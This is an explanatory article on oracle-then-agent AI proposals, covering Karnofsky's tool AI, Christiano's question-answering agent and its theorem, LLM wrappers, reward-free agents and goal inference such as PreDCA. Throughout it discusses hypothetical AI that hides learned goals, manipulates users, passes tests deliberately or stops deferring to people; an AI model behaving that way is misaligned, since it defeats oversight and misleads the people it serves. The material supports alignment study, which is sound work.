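# Building an AI agent from an oracle: hard-coded optimisation and the inner alignment problem

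## What is an oracle-then-agent plan?

An oracle-then-agent plan is a two-step proposal for building an AI that acts in the world. Developers first build an AI of roughly human ability that only answers questions. They then use it to build a second AI that takes actions, and they write that AI's search for good actions by hand instead of training a network to search. Such plans belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Researchers have proposed several since about 2011. The name is only a convenient label, and no single paper defines the family.

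The smallest version fits in a few lines of code. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a published exchange between Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to found Skype. In one of the emails Karnofsky sketched a program that works roughly like this:

```
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = judge(outcome)
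    if score beats the best so far, keep this action
report the action that was kept
```

Suppose a hospital manager wants shorter waits in the emergency department and lists three options: hire two nurses, open a second triage desk, or send ambulances to the next town. The question-answerer predicts an average wait of 50 minutes after the first, 42 after the second and 31 after the third. The judge gives higher scores to shorter waits, so the loop keeps the ambulance option. In Karnofsky's version, the program prints that recommendation and stops, and a person decides what to do. If a programmer replaces the last line with an instruction to send the order to the dispatchers, the program acts on its recommendation without a person deciding first.

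The question-answerer in this program is an *oracle*, an AI whose only output is answers to questions, such as a model that returns the chance of rain tomorrow. Most proposals use a *predictor*, an oracle trained to estimate how likely a statement or an observation is. Changing the program's last line turns the whole program into an *agent*, a system that chooses actions for the results it expects them to have. For example, a heating controller is an agent if it switches on at five because it predicts that this will make the house warm by seven. The loop is an *optimiser*, a process that searches among options for one that scores highly on some objective, as a route planner does when it compares roads by travel time. The loop counts as hard-coded optimisation because programmers wrote it line by line, even though the predictor it calls may be a neural network whose workings nobody wrote.

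A *training objective* is the score used to select a model during training. For a weather predictor, it could be the gap between the forecast and the recorded temperature. *Outer alignment* means that the stated objective matches what people want. The hospital program lacks it because the manager wanted patients to see a doctor sooner but chose a number that also falls when patients go elsewhere. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues the stated objective. Suppose a drone controller is trained to land on a marked pad in simulations where the pad is always in the shade. It may learn to seek shade instead, and its developers may not find out until the pad is in the sun.

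A hand-written search looks attractive because its goal is stated in the code, where anyone can read it. Much of the dispute about these plans is over whether this removes inner misalignment or only moves it somewhere less visible.

### Two ways to use the oracle

The oracle can stay inside the agent as a working part. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives an example in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, using a box that answers yes-or-no questions. Whenever the agent must choose between two actions, a fixed program asks the box which one the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, then follows the more probable answer. Two options at a time are enough because a long string of binary choices can encode any message. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, more recent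 design called Scientist AI, which places any agency in a scaffold, ordinary code that calls a predictor and acts on its outputs.

Alternatively, the oracle designs the agent and then has no further role. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that people could ask a capable oracle for advice on how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky had already proposed something close to this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky thought a question-answering system could help researchers work out what goal to give an agent and let them test a candidate goal safely before building it into anything.

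These two arrangements go wrong in different ways. When the oracle is a component, every decision depends on a question that developers can log and read, and a bad answer affects one decision at a time, though a systematic error would affect many. An oracle that designs the agent has all its influence through the design, and nobody needs to consult it again once the agent is running. The designed agent may also be far more capable than the oracle, whereas an agent with an oracle inside it has only the oracle's knowledge plus whatever the search adds. The boundary between the two isn't firm, because, as Tallinn pointed out, a loop around a predictor can query it for improvements to its own code and install them, which turns the component into a designer.

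### Why human level, and why not stop there

Proposers want an oracle of about human ability because people can still check its work, just as an engineer can follow an argument that another engineer could have produced. Such an oracle should also be less able to manipulate the people who read its answers, which are its only way to affect the world. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the machine. He still judged oracles "strictly safer" than AIs that are not restricted to answering questions.

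Checking has limits even at this level, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes several in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Some answers, like the solution to a puzzle, are easy to check even if they were hard to find. But when an answer comes as a summary, it can leave out the one drawback that people would have cared about. People also check less as they trust a system more.

"Human level" is also ambiguous. Christiano uses it as a minimum, meaning that the box must never give an answer predictably worse than a reference human would, but the argument from safety needs a maximum. Karnofsky imagined a prediction method of human quality running on better hardware, with more data than any person could take in. Such a machine's abilities would exceed human level. Karnofsky acknowledged this and called it "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the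 user wanted. A developer who wants both usefulness and safety therefore has to keep the system between the minimum and the maximum, and a system may be within that range on one subject and far above it on another.

Gwern argues that developers won't stop at a human-level oracle, even if it is comparatively safe, because agents outperform tools (Gwern's word, after Karnofsky, for AIs that only compute and advise). Part of the argument is economic. Having a person approve each action slows the process down, and the wait takes up a larger share of the time as the machine gets faster. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a decision takes, improving the machine can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseers take up half the time of each decision can therefore at most double its speed by improving the machine. Human involvement can also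 reduce accuracy. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, on Gwern's account, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. It does better wherever choosing helps, such as in deciding which examples to learn from, how long to compute, or which experiment to run next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves of human players, then went from professional strength to superhuman by playing against itself.

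The economic half of this has held up well. Yoshua Bengio, whose own design begins with a predictor that has no goals, told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in April 2026 that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals. The claim about intelligence is weaker than it looks, at least as an objection to oracles. A network can choose which part of an image to examine, or which training example to study next, and still output only answers to questions. Even AlphaGo's self-play affected nothing outside a simulated board. Most of Gwern's examples show that question-answerers benefit from freedom in how they compute and learn, not that they must act on the world. The exceptions are cases where the useful data has to come from experiments in the outside world, which somebody or something must carry out.

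Byrnes replied to Gwern in 2019, with stated low confidence. The post assumes that the technical problem of making an oracle safe has been solved, and addresses only whether competition would make safe oracles pointless. Byrnes wrote that if the first oracle is too weak, people can use its advice to build stronger successors, with a human making each change. Choosing some other safe design wouldn't avoid the coordination problem, Byrnes argued, because every safe design will have a more powerful, less safe variant that someone is tempted to build, so people must eventually agree to stop somewhere. Byrnes thought oracles were a good place to stop because a rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to verify it. There would also be a technical barrier between an oracle and a freely acting agent, whereas a rogue employee could quite easily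 remove the restraints from an existing agent.

It is doubtful that there is much of a barrier between an oracle and an agent. Tallinn argued in 2011 that an oracle is inherently unstable because a "trivial" master program turns it into a powerful optimiser, for example by repeatedly asking it which packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely." Byrnes conceded that the barrier was probably not very high and that there might be none. This is awkward for anyone who favours an oracle-then-agent plan, because the plan depends on the step from oracle to agent being short, and a short step makes it hard to maintain a policy of stopping at oracles. In a 2022 note at the head of the post, Byrnes warned that it "has some errors" and is "certainly not reflective"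 of the author's current thinking.

### The early debate over oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard early treatment of oracle AI, which it defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper reviews methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with a system this restricted.

Karnofsky objected in the same year that this literature pictured the oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with a goal of its own that its keepers had to contain. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was a critique of the organisation later known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it offered Google Maps as a better picture. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no overarching aim, and so no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky called this a "tool"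 and compared two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, and the agent executes the action. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, Karnofsky expected that they could run most advanced AI as a tool. (By the definition given earlier, a tool of this sort is an oracle.)

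Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that the short program hid most of the difficulty. No computer can run through every possible action, so some procedure has to choose which ones to examine, and the resulting plan depends on that procedure as well as on the stated goal. Showing the result to a person is also difficult, because nobody can tell by reading a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. If programmers respond by giving higher scores to plans that people find understandable, the search begins to select for what people will believe. These difficulties lie in the prediction, the search and the scoring, which are the same whether the last line of the program prints the action or performs it. The reply doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and a person who reads a recommendation can still refuse it.

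### Where an unintended goal could enter

A goal that nobody chose could enter such a plan at four places, the first of which is the oracle. Yudkowsky argued in an older essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that even a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick one answer from an enormous space of possible responses. Karnofsky thought this argument confused calculating with wanting. When he asked Tallinn which function in the little program was the worrying one, Tallinn named the predictor.

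Things can also go wrong in the search. A program that faces real problems will need a learned heuristic, a trained shortcut that selects which options the search examines. Training could in principle turn this heuristic into an optimiser with an objective of its own. The judge is another source of error because it scores outcomes by an approximation of what people want. A thorough search will find outcomes that the judge scores too highly, as the hospital's loop did with only three options to examine.

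Even if the oracle answers honestly and the search works exactly as written, the finished design may still be something that no one should switch on. In the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John considers asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and says the hard part is finding a good plan that isn't also hostile to human values. When the plan is a blueprint for an agent, reviewers have to spot that hostility by reading the design.

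## How can a question-answerer be turned into an agent by a fixed program?

Christiano's plan is the most detailed of those that keep the oracle inside the agent. It answers a question he posed in *The Steering Problem* (2014). Suppose programmers have a black box with human-level mental abilities, which they can use but can't look inside. Can they write a program around it that is as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities?

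Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. Programmers could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but they would almost certainly leave something out. An AI that imitates successful organisers can't do better than they do. And if the AI maximises people's satisfaction with the conference, it will maximise whatever the questionnaire measures. In the post on Arbital, Christiano tries to avoid these problems by asking the box what the user would decide after long deliberation.

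### The program

Christiano makes two assumptions about the box. One is the human-level minimum, in a precise form: nobody can pick out a set of questions on which they would expect the reference human to be right more often than the box. The other is that the box's language is at least as expressive as mathematical notation. Christiano then works with the least convenient box that fits, a "math intuition module" that takes a mathematical statement and returns a probability. Given the statement "this program prints 1", for instance, it might return 0.7 without running the program. The agent looks roughly like this:

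```
repeat:
    p = box("after deliberating about state X, the user outputs 1")
    if p is above 0.5, output 1; otherwise output 0
    use more questions of the same kind to update X
```

If the agent has to answer an email, and each character takes eight bits, then a reply of 200 characters takes 1,600 questions, each of which includes the bits chosen so far. The program never compares two whole replies. It only asks whether the next bit should be 0 or 1, and the right answer depends on which good replies begin that way. So the box does all the planning, and the hard-coded optimisation amounts to checking whether one number is above a half. (A program that compared whole replies would face 2<sup>1600</sup> of them.)

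The state, X, is the agent's memory. When a new observation arrives, the program queries the box about how the user would want the memory to change. This makes the user's task harder, because the same memory can fit many situations. If the memory records only that a door was open, the user can't tell whether someone forgot to close it or broke in, and has to weigh the possibilities by how likely they are. Christiano mentions this complication and then sets it aside.

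The box accepts only mathematics, so the programmers must define "the user" and "after deliberating" mathematically. They define the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, by supplying examples of the user's behaviour and a rule for learning a model from them. They define deliberation by describing a simple interactive environment in which the modelled user can think, grow smarter, develop new sciences or even simulate a civilisation. The definition only has to give the question a definite meaning, even if nobody can run the process it describes, just as "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi" refers to a definite digit that nobody has calculated.

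At the end of the deliberation the user outputs 0 or 1. To keep the analysis simple, Christiano supposes that the user gives every possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks at random in such a way that

P(user outputs 1) − P(user outputs 0) = U(1) − U(0).

Here U(1) is the utility of everything that follows if the agent outputs 1 now and keeps making its own decisions afterwards. The user picks each option 50% of the time if they are equally good, and picks the better one 60% of the time if it is better by 0.2.

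The user answers at random because always naming the best option can lead the agent to take bad risks. Christiano illustrates the problem in a related post, *Approval directed agents*. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it predicts the judgment of someone who knows whether the bridge is sound. If that person always names the best action, the most likely answer is "drive", so the agent takes a 1% risk of disaster even when a detour would add only a few minutes. Under the random rule, suppose the utility is 1 for crossing safely, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse. The user then says "drive" 50.25% of the time if the bridge is sound and 0.25% of the time if it isn't. A box that doesn't know which is true should put the chance of "drive" at 49.75%, just under half, so the agent takes the detour.

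### The theorem and its proof

Call this agent A, and let B be any other AI. Christiano's theorem is that if running B would lead to higher expected utility than running A, by the user's judgment after deliberation, then running B yields a set of questions that B is more likely than A to answer correctly. An answer is correct if it matches what the user would output.

To prove it, let B run, and suppose that it makes *n* decisions. Write V<sub>k</sub> for the expected utility if B makes the first *k* decisions and A then takes over. V<sub>0</sub> is the value of running A from the start, and V<sub>n</sub> is the value of running B to the end. At decision *k*, B's choice is worth V<sub>k</sub> if A makes all the later decisions, and A's choice is worth V<sub>k−1</sub>. Under the user's random rule, the difference in utility between two options equals the difference in their chances of being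 right, so

P(B is right on question *k*) − P(A is right on question *k*) = V<sub>k</sub> − V<sub>k−1</sub>.

When we add this up over all *n* questions, every V in the middle is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V<sub>n</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>. B's chance of being right on a question picked at random from its run is therefore higher than A's by (V<sub>n</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>) / *n*. The middle terms cancel only because the user values each option assuming that A will make the later decisions.

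Consider an invented example with three decisions about the conference. On its own, A would book a small hall, and the conference would be worth 0.50. B books a large hall, opens registration to students and schedules long breaks, and the resulting conference is worth 0.80.

| Question in B's run | Utility if A decides this and everything after | Utility if B decides this and A everything after | Chance A is right | Chance B is right |
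|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hall or large? | 0.50 | 0.45 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Members only, or students too? | 0.45 | 0.65 | 40% | 60% |
| Short breaks or long? | 0.65 | 0.80 | 42.5% | 57.5% |

B is more likely to be wrong about the hall, since A would have admitted only members and left the large hall half empty. But B more than makes up for this on the other two questions. Its total gain over the three questions is 0.30, or ten percentage points per question, so on average B is right 55% of the time and A 45%.

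The theorem is most useful when B is the reference human, who makes each decision by guessing what the user would conclude. If the human got better results than A, we should expect the human to be right more often than the box on some questions, which would contradict Christiano's first assumption. So A does at least as well as the human would, which is roughly the goal of the steering problem.

Dividing by *n* is a weakness, though. If B's advantage of 0.30 were spread over a million decisions, B would be right only 0.00003 percentage points more often per question, which no realistic test of the box would detect. The whole loss could also come from one disastrous answer. Christiano's *The state of the steering problem* acknowledges something close to this, saying that all of the proposed solutions assume that the box's errors are very small, or come mostly at the beginning, or that no small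 set of decisions is "make or break". It lists designing algorithms that can survive a modest number of failures at the worst possible moments as an open problem.

### Christiano's reservations

Most of Christiano's doubts about the scheme arise because nobody can ever carry out the deliberation, so no experiment will reveal whether the definition is a bad one. The imagined user, after spending a very long time thinking inside an artificial environment, might also become convinced that they are in a simulation and start behaving erratically. A perfect box would then predict the erratic answer, and the agent would act on it.

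For the same reason, developers can't train the box on the questions it will have to answer. They can train it on statements they know how to check, and must rely on its skill carrying over to statements about a deliberation that nobody has observed. Christiano describes this as a kind of transfer learning that "may or may not occur in practice". This matters for inner alignment because the theorem requires the box to be as good as the human on the agent's real questions, but training and testing can only show that it is good on other questions. A box that had learned something slightly different from "give the right answer" could pass every test and fail once the agent was running.

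Christiano also doubted that AI would come in the form of a general question-answerer, since many approaches to AI depend on finding strategies that work well in practice. *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* therefore poses the same problem for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Even so, Christiano thought the question-answering design was more likely to succeed than to fail malignantly, and that if it failed it would probably just not work. The post gives no argument for this. *The state of the steering problem*, a later summary, calls the design a "reasonable candidate solution" but hard to test and hard to adapt to realistic abilities. It also mentions a separate worry that a system's components might behave in undesirable ways internally, though Christiano wrote "I don't really know" about whether this was serious.

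### Two attempts at a more ordinary deliberation

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tries to replace the impossible deliberation with one that a person can carry out. The person spends a few days on a question and can ask the program any related question along the way. The program uses a predictor that reads a log of earlier questions and answers and predicts the next entry. In 99% of cases, the program returns the predicted answer. In the other 1%, the person also works through a training question, and the program adds their answer to the log.

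The first version draws its training questions at random. Christiano explains that this fails because almost all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every meaningful question. The person might also behave oddly if 100,000 coin flips happened to produce a sensible question about scientific method. To fix this, Christiano proposes training the predictor to guess which questions come up in actual use, then drawing the training questions from its guesses. If it guesses well, training questions and real questions have the same distribution.

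This is an improvement. According to the state-of-the-problem post, the main advantage of using a predictor is that developers can train and test it directly on important questions. But the change only makes the typical training question resemble the typical real one. A question the agent faces only once, such as whether to disable a safeguard, may never come up in training. The scheme also needs a very powerful predictor, and Christiano rated it "promising but unsatisfying".

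*Approval directed agents* makes the deliberation shorter and simpler. For each available action, a fixed loop asks the oracle what rating from 0 to 1 a person would give it after a few hours' thought. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A few hours of thinking is much closer to ordinary life than an age in a simulated environment, so the predicted person should behave more like the real one. However, the agent will only do what looks good to the person, even when it could have found something better. Christiano also noticed that the oracle might pursue goals internally in order to predict ratings well. The suggested remedy is to have the person's predicted approval govern the internal steps too. Christiano thought the most important question to study next was probably whether anyone could build such an agent.

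A 2026 reassessment, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, is sympathetic to the idea but not to Christiano's later methods for training such agents. It points out that no real person could rate the plans, because a capable agent might consider billions or trillions of them and would represent them in terms that people can't read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, and it isn't clear what happens when the substitute's ratings differ from the person's. The substitute is also limited to what the person knows, but an agent inventing a new kind of nanotechnology may need to evaluate plans built on concepts that the person has never heard of.

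### A planning oracle

Others have proposed similar designs, in which a program coordinates a few capable parts. One appears in a comment, signed Eli, under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The comment opens with a disclaimer that these are personal notes, but it is unusually specific about what the plan would need.

The user types a request such as "cure cancer", with any conditions, such as that the cure must not harm the biosphere or cost too much. A language component works out what the user means and asks about anything unclear. Next, a planning module assumes the goal has been achieved and generates hundreds or perhaps millions of action sequences that lead to it, with a simulation of each. A model of the human ranks these plans by how much the user would like them. The user then explores the best ones through an interface that explains them simply and points out the consequences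 most likely to upset the user. Finally, the user either carries out a plan or has the AI do it, and having the AI do it turns the planning oracle into an agent.

Programmers would write the sequence of steps and the rule that passes on the highest-ranked plans. The comment doesn't explain how to build the parts, but the language component, the human model and the simulator would surely have to be learned. So would much of the plan generation, and Eli expects the mental tricks that help with planning to be the sort of thing that gives rise to learned optimisers. "Clearly, this setup depends on having a solution to inner alignment," Eli writes. The comment ends with four unsolved problems:

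1. How can the system search through plans without producing a learned optimiser with goals of its own?
2. How can it stay uncertain about what is right, without eventually concluding that it has learned all it can from people and need not defer to them?
3. How can developers build a very good model of a human, and how would they know that it was good enough to rely on?
4. How can they stop the planner from finding plans that rank highly only because of the human model's blind spots?

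Eli claims the design would be feasible if someone solved these problems. That may be true, but they make up a large part of the alignment problem, and writing the sequence of steps by hand doesn't solve any of them.

### Wrappers around language models

*Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* starts from a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text. The author argues that training a model only to extrapolate can't teach it which information it may share with whom, so it needs a good operator. The author proposes using a second, smaller AI as the operator, trained for alignment, which would handle all contact with the world and decide when to call the LLM. This wrapper wouldn't have to store everything about human values because it could get that information from the LLM. The author also hopes the wrapper would never become very intelligent, since it could always leave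 the hard thinking to the LLM.

In this design both the language model and the wrapper that controls it are learned, so there is no hard-coded optimisation to inspect. The author writes "I don't know" in answer to the question of how to train the wrapper. The author also accepts that a learned optimiser inside the language model might take control of the wrapper, and doesn't know how real the danger is. One commenter objected that a small wrapper wouldn't understand the subtler effects of the language model's proposals, while a wrapper clever enough to do so would be as hard to align as any other powerful AI. Someone replied that the wrapper might only have to work for one step, up to an AI somewhat better than the best human researchers, which could then help with the next step. That is possible, but someone would still need to know how to train the first wrapper.

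The wrapper can instead be ordinary code written around a learned language model. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents that work by calling a language model repeatedly for different mental tasks, with their goals written in plain language and stored where people can read them. Whether the agent pursues a stored goal depends on what the language model does with that text each time the wrapper calls it.

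### Reward-free agents

The fixed program is smallest in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI alignment solution highly performing reward free agents*. The author wants to avoid reinforcement learning because a system that maximises a reward may find ways to get it without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The proposed agent is a text predictor further trained on questions and answers. A short program gives it the latest observation, a description of the user's values and goals, and a question about which action is best, then carries out the answer. The author expects the answer to be the action that people would consider best in hindsight. Unlike Christiano's program, which compares two options, this one compares none. The predictor names the action itself, so any search for good actions has to happen inside a trained network.

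The author admits that the plan needs test-time learning and continual learning, neither of which has been publicly solved yet. Test-time learning here means training the model further on the particular question it has to answer, and continual learning is the ability to keep absorbing new experience. Current reasoning models don't qualify as test-time learners in this sense, because developers train their reasoning with reinforcement learning, which might reintroduce unwanted goals.

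The plan also assumes that supervised learning, which trains a model to match given answers, produces a predictor that doesn't try to make its own predictions come true. The author proposes a test. Someone tells the model that it has always answered "no" before, and that they will put the queen of hearts on the table if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". They then ask whether the card will be a heart. A model that picks its answer in order to be right answers "yes", because the card will then be a heart. A model that only predicts should expect a random card, given its past answers, and answer "no", because a random card has a 25% chance of being a heart.

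The test depends heavily on that last piece of information. If the model assigns probability *q* to saying "yes", the chance of a heart is *q* + 0.25(1 − *q*), which exceeds one half when *q* exceeds one third. A pure predictor with no idea what it is about to say would set *q* at one half, put the chance of a heart at 62.5% and answer "yes", just as a scheming one would. The author concedes that a predictor with no opinion about its own answer may behave like an agent.

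Even a clear "no" would be evidence about a training method, not about the model that people eventually use. The author recommends testing a human-level model and then using the same method to train a superintelligent one, since a superintelligent model could recognise the test and pass it deliberately. This brings back Christiano's problem of transfer, because developers would be relying on a result from one kind of model to hold for another. The author also argues that models that pursue goals are a tiny fraction of all possible models, so training is as unlikely to produce one by accident as a random Python program is to find the shortest path through a graph. However, training selects models that predict well, so the argument works only if pursuing goals never helps with prediction. The author's intuition is that the probability is small but "not extremely small".

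Self-fulfilling answers also cause trouble when the model is in use. If one of the available actions would manipulate the user into believing it had been the best choice, naming that action makes the model's prediction come true. The author proposes training the model on controlled cases, such as a text game that it can win honestly or by exploiting a bug, with the honest move always marked as correct. Later versions would learn from new examples approved unanimously, or nearly so, by a jury of earlier versions and perhaps a human. Such a jury can catch a mistake that only one version makes. But because each version learns from examples its predecessors approved, later versions may well share a subtle fault in the first.

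## Can the goal be read out of the oracle's world model?

Christiano's program and its relatives learn what the user wants by asking an oracle questions, so they depend on its answers. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a post by Jeremy Gillen and two co-authors, proposes looking inside the oracle instead. A model that predicts the world well has to predict the people in it, which is hard without representing what they want. If developers could find that representation, they could use it as the goal of a search they had written themselves.

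The post assumes that the first AI with general human-level abilities will resemble EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games by building a model of each game and searching through possible moves in it. The AI would have a much larger model and a more capable search. To keep the problem simple, the post has the AI serve a single person, called the operator.

### From predictions to a goal

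Developers first train a world model solely to predict observations. The model keeps a latent state, an internal summary of the current situation, and updates it with each new observation.

While the world model trains, a program called the "Agentometer" searches it for anything that behaves like an agent, and a recogniser program picks out the operator. Together they produce guesses, with probabilities, about the operator's policy, the rule for what the operator would do in any situation. A "Utiliscope" then turns these into guesses about the operator's utility function, which assigns a number to every sequence of latent states.

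Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to goals, usually starting from a record of what somebody did. Here it starts from everything the world model has learned about what the operator would do, including in situations that never arose, so psychology, neuroscience and other people's behaviour all count as evidence.

Once the inferred utility function is good enough, developers attach an "action selector". Like Karnofsky's loop, this is hard-coded optimisation, but it searches over sequences of actions, using the world model to predict their outcomes and the inferred utility function to score them. Learned heuristics speed up the search by predicting its result. As further training improves the world model, the estimate of the operator's goals should improve too.

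### Weighing candidate goals

Many utility functions fit any one person's behaviour. The Utiliscope chooses between them by favouring goals that are short to describe and that the operator is good at achieving.

The authors call the first quality intelligence, or g. Take the operator's policy π and a candidate utility function U. Work out how much utility π would get on average across the worlds the operator might be in, then do the same for policies drawn at random, and see how often a random one does at least as well:

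g(π | U) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(a random policy gets at least as much expected utility as π).

If one random policy in 256 does at least as well as the operator, g is 8. If only one in 512 does, g is 9.

The second quality is K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The probability of U is then proportional to

2<sup>g(π | U)</sup> × 2<sup>−K(U)</sup>.

A more complicated goal is therefore justified only if, for each bit it adds, it at least halves the share of random policies that do as well as the operator.

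Suppose the operator usually leaves work promptly but sometimes stays late, and occasionally misses the bus. The numbers here are invented and far smaller than real ones would be.

| Candidate goal | K | g | Weight, 2<sup>g−K</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| U<sub>1</sub>: get home early | 10 | 8 | 1/4 |
| U<sub>2</sub>: get home early, but never leave a colleague to lock up alone | 14 | 13 | 1/2 |
| U<sub>3</sub>: the same as U<sub>2</sub>, but miss the bus on certain listed days | 40 | 20 | about 1/1,000,000 |

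U<sub>2</sub> is four bits longer than U<sub>1</sub> but raises g by five, so it is twice as likely. U<sub>3</sub> fits the operator's behaviour best, because it treats every missed bus as intentional, but the list of days makes it far too long. This is how the method is meant to handle irrational people. Treating a mistake as a mistake lowers g a little, but writing it into the goal would usually lengthen the goal by more.

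Now suppose the operator has a chess app. The app's goal is simple (K = 5) and the app is very good at achieving it (g = 20), so "win at chess" gets a weight of 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. If the recogniser gives the app and the operator equal probability of being the operator, the chess goal ends up with 99.998% of the probability. If the recogniser gives the real operator 99%, the chess goal still ends up with 99.8%. The operator's own goals become more probable than the chess goal only if the recogniser gives the app a probability below about one in 44,000.

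The paper acknowledges this danger, listing chess bots, evolution and thermometers among the things that might, with a simpler goal, score higher than a human. It accepts that the recogniser might have to be very robust. A footnote suggests a likelihood that rises with g up to some point and then falls, since people are intelligent but imperfect. That would penalise an app that pursues winning far more effectively than any person pursues any goal. But developers would need to know roughly how good the operator is at achieving their own goals, measured by a standard the developers haven't yet found.

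The post says the method solves outer alignment as long as it has found the operator and inferred the utility function correctly. Nearly all of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. The authors implemented a small example, with short lists of possible policies, goals and environments, and an agent clearly separated from its surroundings. A working system would need to estimate the same quantities over enormous spaces.

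### Retargeting a search

The proposal grew out of an idea from John Wentworth, who mentored its authors. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) assumes that a network has already learned to search, that this search can take different goals, and that the network's concepts roughly match human ones. Developers would use interpretability tools, methods for working out what the parts of a network represent, to find the concept they want the AI to aim at. They would then find the search and point it at that concept. Wentworth says this "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", though developers still have to choose the right target.

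Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that trained networks would contain such a search. Shah argued, much as Yudkowsky had, that most of the work in a search is choosing which plans to examine, and added that the shortcuts for choosing them may suit only one goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose stored endgame results are useless for maximising its number of pawns instead of winning. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal, such as using straight-line distance to guide a search for any destination in a maze.

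Gillen et al. avoid the first part of this dispute because programmers write the search and know exactly where to put its goal. They don't entirely avoid the second part, because the estimate of the operator's goals is meant to change as the world model improves, and heuristics trained under an old estimate may steer the search away from plans that the new one would favour.

### PreDCA

The measure g comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents. Kosoy's own proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), relies on a theory of which programs the universe is running. To determine this, Kosoy and Appel define the bridge transform in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have been different had its output been different. For example, a heating program is running if the room would have been colder had the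 program returned "off" instead of "on".

PreDCA looks among the running programs for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. It calls these precursors, tries to work out which of them are human, and has the AI pursue a combination of the humans' utility functions. The precursor test would usually rule out the chess app, which couldn't have stopped the AI from being built. But it wouldn't rule out the software that manages the data centre's power supply, so PreDCA still needs a classifier.

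Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents a later version, first renamed Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. It adds another way to identify the user. The AI starts up in a room with one person, and for a while each affects the other more quickly and directly than any other agent does. The AI infers goals only from that person as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing their mind. Kosoy describes the protocol as still informal.

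Kosoy also hopes to deal with inner misalignment this way. In a design that computes its actions from its beliefs, a hidden optimiser would have to take the form of a false hypothesis about the world, which the AI could learn to reject. Martín Soto, in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubts that this makes the problem much easier. The AI must search a huge space of hypotheses to find the true ones, and ruling out the dangerous ones may be about as hard as finding a safe AI.

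### Finding a person inside a network

Both proposals require finding the operator among everything else that the AI represents. Gillen and the co-authors admit that it is unclear "even in principle" how to identify all the programs inside a neural network. One reader asked why the mathematics was needed if developers with tools that good could just watch which set of preferences became active when the AI was thinking about the operator. One author replied that the formula should reduce how much developers need to understand. If they could list every computation in the world model, they could measure g for each one and discard those with low scores. But nobody knows what to put on the list. The author suggested subnetworks, or pairs of regions in the space of the network's internal activity, but conceded that neither would be practical to search.

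To calculate g, developers have to recognise the operator in the world model, then repeatedly replace the operator's policy with a random one and see what happens. Replacing the policy is easy in an ordinary traffic simulator, because the code for the driver is separate from the code for the car. But in a neural network, the same numbers may represent the driver, the car and the road.

The bridge transform is meant to solve this in theory. Soto objects that it finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which aren't always the programs the universe is running. For example, one program might try to prove a set of axioms consistent while another tries to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. So even if only the first is running, changing the second one's output would change the world, and the bridge transform would wrongly count both as running.

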